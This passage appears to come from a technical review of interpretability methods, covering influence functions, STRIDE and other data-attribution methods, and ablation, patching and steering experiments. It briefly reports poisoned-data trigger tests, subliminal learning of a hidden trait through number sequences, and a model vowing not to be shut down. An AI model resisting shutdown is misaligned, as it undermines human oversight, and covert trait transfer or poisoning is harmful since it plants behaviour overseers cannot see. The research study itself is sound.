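| Poisoned data, one trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
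| Poisoned data, five triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, all three gradient methods did worse on Llama 2 than picking an example at random. They did somewhat better on Mistral, at 10 to 21%.

These tests mostly assume which examples are influential instead of measuring their influence. For harmful data, the assumption has good support for the examples as a group. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on a mixed set raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.24% to 90.48%, while harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. But this doesn't show that each harmful example mattered more than every harmless one. The assumption also favours activation similarity, because examples of the same class tend to resemble each other. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method selected. For emotions and grammar, the examples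 chosen by activation similarity produced better models. This is evidence that those examples were useful to train on, but it doesn't show how much they influenced the original model.

Li and colleagues give three explanations for the poor results. First, damping may overwhelm the Hessian. If the loss curves in only a few directions, the inverse of H + λI is close to 1/λ in all the others, and the influence function reduces to a gradient product. The nearly identical results for LiSSA and the gradient product fit this explanation. However, the inverse is close to 1/λ in every direction only if the curvature is small compared with λ. With λ = 0.1, the inverse scales a direction with a curvature of 10 by about 0.1 and a flat direction by 10.

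Second, fine-tuning may stop at a point where the gradients are unreliable. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated during fine-tuning, while that of activation similarity stayed high.

The third explanation is that the weights can change without a corresponding change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model answer harmful requests. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because they also account for the direction of the change and can predict very different effects for two changes of the same size.

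### A different target for the formula

Bae and colleagues defended the formula in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022). They argued that in deep networks it approximates something other than leave-one-out retraining. Deng and colleagues give the technical name, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished weights θ̂ and looks for new weights θ that minimise

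(1/n) Σ D(zᵢ; θ, θ̂) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖² + ε L(z, θ)

D measures how far the model's output on a training example moves from its current output. The second term keeps the weights close to their current values, and the last term reduces the influence of z when ε = −1/n. Grosse and colleagues used a target of this kind for their large language models.

The difference appears when training stops early. Suppose the model of four numbers stops at θ = 5 instead of reaching the mean, 4. Retraining to the end without the 10 would give 2, a move of −3, of which −1 would come from finishing the training. The new target keeps the outputs close to 5 while worsening the fit to the 10. Without the term in λ, its minimum is at 3.33, a move of −1.67. The influence formula at θ = 5 predicts −1.25, which is much closer to −1.67 than to the −3 from retraining.

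This is a sound defence of the formula as a description of how the finished model responds to a small change. It also means that agreement with the new target doesn't establish what would have happened if a document had been missing from the start. Establishing that still requires evidence from retraining.

Another response is to correct for incomplete training. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, averaged influence scores over several stages of fine-tuning and subtracted the scores the model gave before fine-tuning. The method scored 0.92 on average at tracing false statements to the faulty examples in the training data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers chose this task because leave-one-out retraining would take too much computation, so the result does not directly test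 what deleting those examples would do.

### Influence without inverting the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They consider many sets of weights near the trained ones and measure whether the loss on a training example rises and falls together with the loss on the test example. The probability of each set of weights w is proportional to

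exp(−Σ L(zᵢ, w) − (γ/2) ‖w − θ̂‖²)

This favours weights that fit the training data and lie close to the trained weights θ̂, with γ controlling how close. A standard result from statistical physics says that if an example's share of the loss rises slightly, the average test loss changes at the rate

−Cov(L(z, w), L(z_test, w))

If the two losses tend to rise together, giving the training example more weight lowers the test loss. In the model of four numbers, with γ = 0, the covariance between the losses on the 10 and the test point 3 is −1.47, so the predicted effect of removing the 10 is −1.47, compared with −1.50 from the original formula. The covariance also accounts for how the losses curve, but it is still a rate for a small change in weight, so it doesn't correct the error in predicting what happens when the 10 is removed completely.

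The covariance exists even when the Hessian has no inverse, as in the two-unit network. To estimate it, the method takes many small training steps with added random noise, while a pull towards θ̂ keeps the weights nearby. At each recorded step, it measures the loss on every training and test example of interest.

On CIFAR-10, with a network of about 2 million weights, the method from Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) matched EK-FAC on LDS, and both beat TRAK. The method did slightly better than EK-FAC with small training sets, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. EK-FAC also had a higher LDS on a language model with 14 million weights. For language models with up to 2.8 billion weights, Kreer and colleagues compared computing time but not accuracy, because retraining would have taken too long. Their method was about 100 times faster on the largest of these models, but it is unknown whether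 its scores are as accurate there. Presenting the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they gave its limits as models of about 3 billion weights and 50 million tokens.

### STRIDE and the largest retraining tests

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, tested attribution on language models trained from scratch with up to 1.38 billion weights. Their method imitates retraining with small corrections to a model's outputs. For each of many overlapping subsets of the data, it learns a correction that improves predictions on that subset and leaves predictions on other examples nearly unchanged. It then applies every correction to a test prompt and records the change in loss, yₖ. If influences simply add up,

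yₖ ≈ Σ wᵢ, over the examples i in subset k

The largest setting had about 11.4 million training examples but only 1,000 subsets, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit. STRIDE chooses one in which few examples have any influence. Laboratories that test pooled blood samples similarly assume that very few people are infected, which lets them identify those people with a small number of well-chosen pools.

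| Method | LDS, 286 million weights | LDS, 1.38 billion weights | Hours at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep, a trained similarity model | 0.141 | not run | 116 (projected) |
| LoGRA, compressed gradients | 0.113 | 0.114 | 52 (projected) |
| GTE, general text similarity | 0.101 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| Keyword overlap | 0.084 | 0.089 | 8.3 |

STRIDE had the highest scores, but its 0.167 is low. The square of that score corresponds to about 3% of the variation in the rankings of retrained models, although noise in those models accounts for some of the shortfall. GTE, which doesn't use the language model, reached about three-quarters of STRIDE's score in less than a third of the time. On fine-tuned models, AirRep beat STRIDE on two of four datasets. Two of the four comparisons used only five or ten subsets, so their rankings are coarse.

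A more direct test gave little support for STRIDE's attributions. Dagli and colleagues briefly trained the models on STRIDE's top 10, 20 or 50 examples and compared the resulting change in the test answer's log-probability with the change from training on random examples. The two changes never differed by more than 0.0125, a relative difference of about 1% in probability, and in two of the twelve comparisons the difference had the wrong sign.

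The assumption that only a few examples matter is also doubtful. STRIDE typically gave a non-zero score to only about 55 examples per prompt in the models trained from scratch, but its calculation includes a penalty designed to produce short lists. Grosse and colleagues' influence scores were much less concentrated.

One of STRIDE's examples shows why a top-ranked passage needs checking. A model with 7 billion weights continued the phrase "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a vow not to be shut down or silenced. STRIDE ranked advice to contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown as the most influential passage. This looks like a match on the shared word "shut", but no one retrained the model without the passage to test whether it affected the continuation.

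### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training passages from which a model learned a fact. Chang and colleagues (2024) found that scoring methods by whether their top passages state the fact can rank the methods wrongly. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they compared keyword search with a gradient method, TrackStar, on a model with 8 billion weights. Keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact, but training the model for one more step on TrackStar's passages affected the model's answer more than training it on the passages from keyword search.

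Part of the reason may be that a model already trained on many statements of a fact learns little from one more. A passage that doesn't state the fact might affect the model's answer more, for example by making a certain kind of answer more likely. Chang and colleagues found that the two rankings became more similar as models grew and trained on more text.

Dagli and colleagues found a similar gap with planted text. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on web pages mixed with copies of some problems from a mathematics test. The model then solved 82 to 90% of the leaked problems, compared with about 10 to 12% of the others. AirRep found the planted copy for 89.8% of the leaked problems the model had memorised and for 94.2% of those it had not. Its success therefore depended on the matching text and did not indicate whether the model had learned from it.

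Methods that use the model also missed many of the copies. LoGRA placed the copy among its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores for 62% of the leaked problems, and STRIDE did so for 33%. Counting the lowest scores is generous, because a strongly negative LoGRA score would mean that training on a problem made the model worse at it, and STRIDE's lowest score is zero, which means no influence. In one model, LoGRA gave 27% of the copies strongly negative scores.

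Training data can influence a behaviour even when it has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls far more often than before. Numbers from a teacher with no such preference did not have this effect.

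The trait usually failed to transfer if the student came from a different base model, which is evidence against a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. The researchers also proved that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the data. A search for text about owls would find nothing in the dataset. A gradient method might do better because it compares effects on the weights, but each of the thousands of sequences may contribute very little.

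### Duplicates and groups

Removing one training example and retraining the network can miss the influence of near-copies. If any one of ten near-copies of a test picture is enough to ensure the correct answer, removing just one doesn't change the answer, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Statisticians call this overdetermination. It also occurs inside networks, where several units can each be enough to produce an output.

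Random subsets can reveal the copies if the subsets are small enough. One copy makes a difference only when the other nine are missing. If each picture is kept with probability α, the chance of this is

(1 − α)⁹

With half of the pictures kept, the chance is about 0.2%, and with a tenth kept it is 39%. In a real case of this kind that Ilyas and colleagues found, datamodels fitted to 10% subsets picked out a set of near-duplicates of a test picture that datamodels fitted to 50% subsets missed. For some other pictures, the larger subsets were more revealing. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small subsets are better at detecting the effects of large groups, and large subsets at detecting more local effects. An example's influence therefore depends on which other examples are present, so a single score can't describe it fully.

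A small group of training examples can also decide a prediction. For about 20% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures that Ilyas and colleagues examined, removing fewer than 40 chosen training pictures out of 50,000 was enough to make networks misclassify the test picture on average. They confirmed most of their estimates by retraining. The best of the other methods they tried, which included influence functions and TracIn, gave estimates of more than 600 pictures. A list of the top few examples would describe such a group poorly, since removing any one of them might have no noticeable effect.

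### From a cause in training to a mechanism

Suppose retraining confirms that networks trained with a certain group of 40 pictures recognise a particular cat, while networks trained without them call it a dog. The pictures are then a cause of the correct answer, but they could have taught the networks to recognise the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour of a sofa on which such cats often sit. Removing the pictures would have the same result in all three cases. Different networks trained on the same pictures might also rely on different cues, and a datamodel would average over these differences.

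Concept Influence narrows the question to the activation of one chosen direction, but it does not show what the network does with that activation. At ICLR, Kreer and colleagues listed as an open question what their method can reveal about a model's internal structure. A researcher has to change the picture or the trained network's activations and see whether the answer changes to find out whether the network recognises the cat by its ears or by the sofa.

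## Intervention evidence: switching units off, up or over

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain unit helps a network recognise a cat by its ears. The direct test is to run the network on a picture of a cat, set that unit's activation by hand, let the later layers calculate as usual, and compare the answer with the one from an untouched run. If f(x) is the output on input x, and f(x; u ← v) is the output on the same input with unit u set to the value v, the effect is

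f(x; u ← v) − f(x)

The runs with and without the change to u have the same input and weights, so any difference in output can only come from that change, not from a common cause. In the two-unit network from the first section, where X switches on both units but the output equals u1, setting u2 to a different value doesn't change the output.

Experiments differ mainly in the choice of v. In ablation, v carries no information about the current input. In activation patching, v comes from another input the researcher chose. In steering, the researcher sets v high or low enough to push the output in some direction.

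### Ablation and its stand-ins

Three stand-ins are common: zero, the unit's average activation over a dataset, and its activation on another input drawn at random (resampling). Suppose that 20% of the inputs to the two-unit network contain X, so each unit has an average activation of 0.2. The effects on the output are:

| Ablation | X present | X absent |
|---|---|---|
| u1 set to zero | −1 | 0 |
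| u1 set to its mean | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| u1 resampled, average over many draws | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| u2, any of the three | 0 | 0 |

All three methods separate u1 from u2, but each can mislead when averaged over a dataset. Zero ablation does nothing when X is absent, because u1 is already 0. If X occurred only once in 1,000 inputs, the average effect would be −0.001, and u1 would look unimportant. With mean ablation, the average effect over all inputs is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, even though every output has changed. Measuring the rise in loss or the absolute change in each output avoids this cancellation.

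The stand-ins also differ in how unnatural they are. Zero means "off" for a unit that is usually at 0, but it is an extreme value for one that stays around 5. The mean may be a value that never occurs, like 0.2 here. A resampled value is always one that the unit takes on real inputs, though the result varies from draw to draw. All three can create combinations that never arise on real inputs, such as u1 = 0 with u2 = 1, so part of the measured effect may come from the strange combination.

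The value used to replace a unit's output can matter a good deal. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated increasing numbers of channels in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Setting channels to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that ReLU outputs zero on many inputs, so later layers often received zeros during training, whereas a channel fixed at its average is unusual.

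### Patching and steering

Ablation shows that the output depends on a unit, but it doesn't show what information the unit supplies. Patching can test a hypothesis about that information, because the hypothesis predicts a particular new output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two prompts. A language model continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt (the source), records a neuron's activation, and copies it into a run on the first prompt (the base).

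If the neuron carries the year, the patched run should give 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the model doesn't get the year from this neuron alone. Some third answer would show that the neuron affects the output, but not that it supplies the year. Ablation could not tell the first case from the third, since either way the model might stop answering 2024. The usual score is the share of prompt pairs for which

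f(base; u ← u(source)) = f(source)

In a language model, a unit has a separate activation at each token, so the researcher also has to choose which token's activation to change. Huang and colleagues patched either at the word that expressed the concept or at the last token of the prompt, depending on the task.

Steering needs no second prompt. The researcher either fixes a unit at a chosen value or adds a multiple of a direction d to a layer's activations:

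h′ = h + αd

A large α can take the network well outside its normal range. Setting u1 to 5 in the two-unit network gives an output of 5, which no real input produces. Steering therefore measures what a unit can do when its activation is forced beyond its usual values. Ablating the unit on inputs where it is naturally active comes closer to measuring what it normally contributes.

### Selective units and important units

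If selectivity were a good guide to a unit's role, removing the most selective units should do the most harm. Morcos and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers. Their index compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average on all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

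"On the importance of single directions for generalization" reports what happened to the loss on new pictures when units were set to zero one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective channels mattered no more than others.

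The negative correlation between selectivity and importance may partly reflect depth. Units in early layers were less selective, and ablating them did more damage, which would produce a negative correlation across the whole network even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues examined the layers separately, they still found a negative relationship in the early ones but none in the later ones. The safer conclusion is that selectivity did not predict importance. They got similar results with mutual information, a measure that also counts units with a little information about many classes.

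How much a unit matters also depends on the network around it. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on partly shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. These networks lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

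However, overall loss can hide damage to a single class. In a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, ruining one class completely would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply to Morcos and colleagues, confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but found that it significantly damages accuracy on a subset of classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

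Selectivity is only weakly related to the damage from ablating a unit, even when the damage is measured on the worst-hit class. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) gives a correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest change in accuracy for any class, so selectivity accounts for about 5% of the variation. The review presumably counts drops as negative, since it adds that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, while many were unimportant. The worst-hit class is also not always the one that the unit responds to most. And an ablation can change the answers on borderline pictures, so some class will usually lose a little accuracy by chance, and the largest drop needs to be compared with those from random disturbances.

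The size of a unit's weights is a better guide. According to Barrett and colleagues, the sum of the weights' absolute values is among the best predictors of whether engineers can remove a channel without harming the network. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity was largely unrelated to this sum.

Results for language models and for other kinds of selectivity are mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones, and another in which removing a "sentiment neuron" had little effect on a network's ability to detect sentiment. They recommend a more specific prediction than "selective units matter". If a network relies on single neurons that respond to curves, removing those neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more. If the network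 relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction that spans many neurons should do more damage than removing any one of them.

### Training networks to be less selective

Whatever value replaces a unit's activation, ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, because training adjusted all the other weights with that unit present. Ablating one unit may also miss an important property that several units share, because the others remain.

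Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss − α × (average selectivity)

Training penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. They applied this to every convolutional layer but not the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starts.

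When selectivity was neither penalised nor rewarded in training, ResNet18 networks had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.57% of new pictures correctly on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Penalising selectivity until it fell to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was back to the level of the ordinary networks, and below about 0.10 it fell further. On CIFAR-10, another type of network kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and lost only about 2% when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and with strong rewards the ResNet18 networks' accuracy fell to about 25%.

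The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of reducing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer's activations for the most selective combinations. The maximum selectivity fell as the penalty grew, although it changed little in the last two convolutional layers. So the penalty seems to have reduced selectivity, at least in the earlier layers.

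These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers don't need as much class selectivity as they usually develop, but they don't show that the selective units in an ordinary network have no effect on its output. If someone retrained the two-unit network so that its output depended on many weakly selective units, u1 would still determine the original network's output. The penalty also applied to all units together and targeted selectivity for whole classes, such as "dog", so a unit that responds to curves or fur might matter more than these results suggest.

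### GPT-4's explanations under two tests

The OpenAI project described earlier produced explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues tested these explanations first by observation and then by intervention.

For the first test, they sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in the original project. A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and placed them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for words that activated each neuron and checked whether those words fitted its explanation. Only 64% of the words that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

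The two rates give an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. So the explanations contain information, but a user who relied on one would often be wrong. Some are also hard to test because their wording is vague. For example, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks, and more than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to".

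The intervention test used tasks that GPT-2 XL solves and that depend on a concept in the explanations. The prompts asked the model to convert miles into kilometres, compare two years, change the tense of a verb or name a country's capital. Huang and colleagues chose groups of neurons in three ways and patched each group between prompts:

- neurons whose explanations matched the concept best
- neurons that were active on examples of the concept and quiet on other words in the test prompts
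- neurons picked at random

If an explanation says what a neuron does in the model, the first group should change the answers far more often than the third, random group. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Neurons with explanations about numbers did somewhat better than random ones, but still much worse than the second group.

In the model's first layer, the second group (the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched the concept) accounted for 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. Activity was therefore a useful guide to which neurons the model used, and the written explanations had lost much of that information. The comparison somewhat favours the second group because the researchers selected its neurons using words from the same test prompts. The useful groups also contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and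 colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer in the predicted way.

### What turns a unit on and what it does

The weights of a language model's neuron help to explain these results. A simple neuron reads from the shared running total, h, with one list of weights, w_in, and writes to it with another, w_out:

activation: a = ReLU(w_in · h)

contribution to the running total: a · w_out

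Collecting the inputs that most activate the neuron shows what it responds to, which depends on its input weights, w_in. The architecture doesn't require its output weights, w_out, to concern the same subject. Even w_out doesn't fully determine the neuron's effect on the answer, because that also depends on what the later layers do with its contribution.

Every unit therefore has two mathematical functions. The first maps an input to the unit's activation. The second maps an activation and an input to the effect of that activation on the output. u1 and u2 share the first function but differ in the second. The "John" neuron in Llama has two unrelated triggers but the same effect on the output for both.

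*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is hard to interpret from its inputs or outputs alone. The feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". A researcher might call it a business feature after seeing only the inputs, or expect it to respond to battles after seeing only the outputs.

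They compared three ways to collect the evidence from which a language model writes a description:

| Method | Evidence for the description |
|---|---|
| MaxAct | Texts that activate the feature most |
| VocabProj | Tokens whose scores the feature's direction would raise or lower if added just before the output |
| TokenChange | Tokens whose scores change most when the researcher fixes the feature at a high value |

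VocabProj takes a single matrix multiplication, W_U · LayerNorm(v), where v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for each token. Because this skips all the layers between the feature and the output, it only predicts the feature's effect. TokenChange measures the effect by running the model twice on a few short texts.

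The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model under study continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. To make the three amplifications comparable, they adjusted the strength of each until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

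Across SAE features and ordinary neurons in four language models, descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, while those based on outputs usually did better on the output test. The differences were often large, up to 15–30%. Combining all three kinds of evidence gave better results on both tests than using any one alone, except that a more elaborate version of MaxAct remained slightly ahead on the input test for one model.

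Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input (MaxAct) and output (VocabProj) descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one, and for 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together, as in "trade war". For the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. An input description is therefore often a fair guess at a feature's effect, but it's not reliable enough to replace a test.

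Knowing how a feature affects the output can also help identify inputs that activate it. Some SAE features seem "dead" because nothing in a large dataset activates them. The researchers took 1,850 such features and built prompts from the tokens that each one would promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds, but only 9.1% of those in the layers' separate contributions. Most of the successful prompts needed only a start marker and one other token. The features they activated had seemed dead because the dataset lacked the right inputs.

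The output test is limited by noise in the judge's choices. Both output methods also describe a feature through individual tokens, which works better for a feature that represents birds than for one that tracks position in a sentence.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes each feature from the start by both the tokens that activate it and the tokens it promotes. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a layer's calculation instead of rebuilding its activations. Each transcoder feature has a reading vector and a writing vector. The method compares the reading vector with the model's word embeddings and with features in earlier layers to predict which tokens will activate the feature. It then runs the model on those tokens and keeps only the ones that do. The writing vector gives a list of tokens that the feature should promote, but the method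 doesn't test this list and treats it as optional. Amplifying the feature, as TokenChange does, would be one way to test it.

### Choosing units to steer with

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that searching for a feature that is active when a behaviour occurs is a poor way to choose a feature for changing that behaviour, although it is the usual first step. The paper gives each SAE feature two scores, both based on the tokens that the feature would promote if its direction went straight to the output, as in VocabProj. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the feature activates. The output score measures how well they match what the model writes when a researcher amplifies the feature.

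Features with high output scores steered the model significantly better. Those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended subject. The study covered one family of models, Google's Gemma 2, and steered with one feature at a time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour did not give the best steering. SAEs often divide one concept among several features, and some unselected features, whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour, steered about as well as the selected ones.

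When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with emotion directions, the effects on its preferences closely matched the correlations found earlier between the directions' activity and those preferences. A correlation is a sensible reason to test a direction, but how well it predicts the effect varies.

The effect of an intervention also depends on where the researcher measures it. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave Llama 3 8B 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked it which of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each statement described. For each trait, they ranked neurons by how well their activations separated its statements from the rest. To make the model name a different trait, they set the top 30% of neurons for that trait to very high values and the top 30% for the correct trait to very low values.

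The prediction of a linear probe on the model's activations switched to the intended trait in over 80% of cases for some traits, but the label the model itself wrote switched in at most about 50%, with large differences between traits. Attempts to make the model answer "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead. These figures are rough because they come from only 60 statements. Naming the trait a statement describes is also different from behaving with that trait.

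The contrast was clearest when the researchers changed the selected neurons in layer 16 alone. This was enough to switch the probe, but it almost never switched the model's own answer to the intended trait. The model may not have relied on the information the probe used, or the other layers may have compensated for the change.

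## When an intervention still misses the mechanism

Layers can compensate for one another because a network often has more than one way to reach the same output. A small change to the two-unit network shows what this does to an ablation experiment. The event X still switches on both units, but the output is now their sum, capped at 1:

u1 = X, u2 = X, output = min(1, u1 + u2)

| Intervention | Output with X present | Output with X absent |
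|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| u1 set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u2 set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u1 set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u2 set to 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two units can each produce an output on their own, removing just one leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, even though removing both eliminates the output. The same overdetermination hides the influence of near-copies in training data. Gradients also fail to show the units' effect, because the output is saturated when both are on.

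The last two rows show that switching on one unit in a run without X can reveal its effect. This test would fail if the output were the smaller of u1 and u2, because switching on one unit would do nothing, but removing either unit in a run with X would remove the output. A researcher who doesn't know how the units combine needs both tests.

### Self-repair in language models

Both units in this network are on whenever X is present, but a backup unit can also stay off until another unit fails. Suppose u1 = X, u2 = max(0, X − u1), and the output is u1 + u2. In ordinary runs u2 is always 0, so recordings of those runs would show no link between u2 and X. If u1 is ablated when X = 1, u2 rises to 1 and the output stays the same.

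In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On prompts that asked for facts, they measured two effects of each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of information.

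In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suggested that networks learn backups because of dropout, which switches parts off at random during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

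Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at smaller parts and more varied text. They ablated single attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move information between positions, while several models read ordinary training text. They defined

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Heads in many later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

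Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before computing its output, a language model divides the running total by a number S that grows with the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, and dividing by a smaller number, S′, amplifies everything that remains:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling has offset more than half of the 0.5 loss, although no other unit has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured to this rescaling.

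The closest real counterpart to the capped network is GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads help write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

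To find backups, the researchers measured how much a head's ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed. In the capped network, the ablation effect of u2 is 0 when u1 is present and 1 when u1 is absent, so the growth is 1. Removing an irrelevant unit would have no effect in either case. In GPT-2 small, this growth ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.665. The result depended on which heads the researchers removed first. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUROC of about 0.40.

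Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on after an ablation. Suppose one unit adds 2 to the output, and a later unit always subtracts half of what the first one adds. Ablating the first unit removes its 2 but also the later unit's −1, so the output falls by only 1. Under the formula above, this counts as self-repair of 1, even though the later unit followed the same rule throughout.

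Researchers tested whether later units act as backups that switch on, using four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they gradually moved one or two central neurons between their values on a true statement and a matching false one, in either direction. If the later units were backups, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped, but they changed roughly linearly. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the central neurons. Lines fitted at three intervention strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between.

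This is good evidence against sudden switching in those units, but it covers one task, and the researchers had selected units whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the same rule. Gong and colleagues, however, describe backup heads in that circuit as dormant. Both accounts explain why a single ablation can underestimate a unit's importance, so self-repair alone doesn't show which mechanism produces it.

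### Activations the network never produces

An ablation can also exaggerate a unit's role. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Each value is 1 away from the midpoint of 4. Setting the neuron to zero puts it 4 below the midpoint, which sends later layers a "false" signal four times as strong as the one from a real false statement, though a researcher might think of it as removing the neuron's information.

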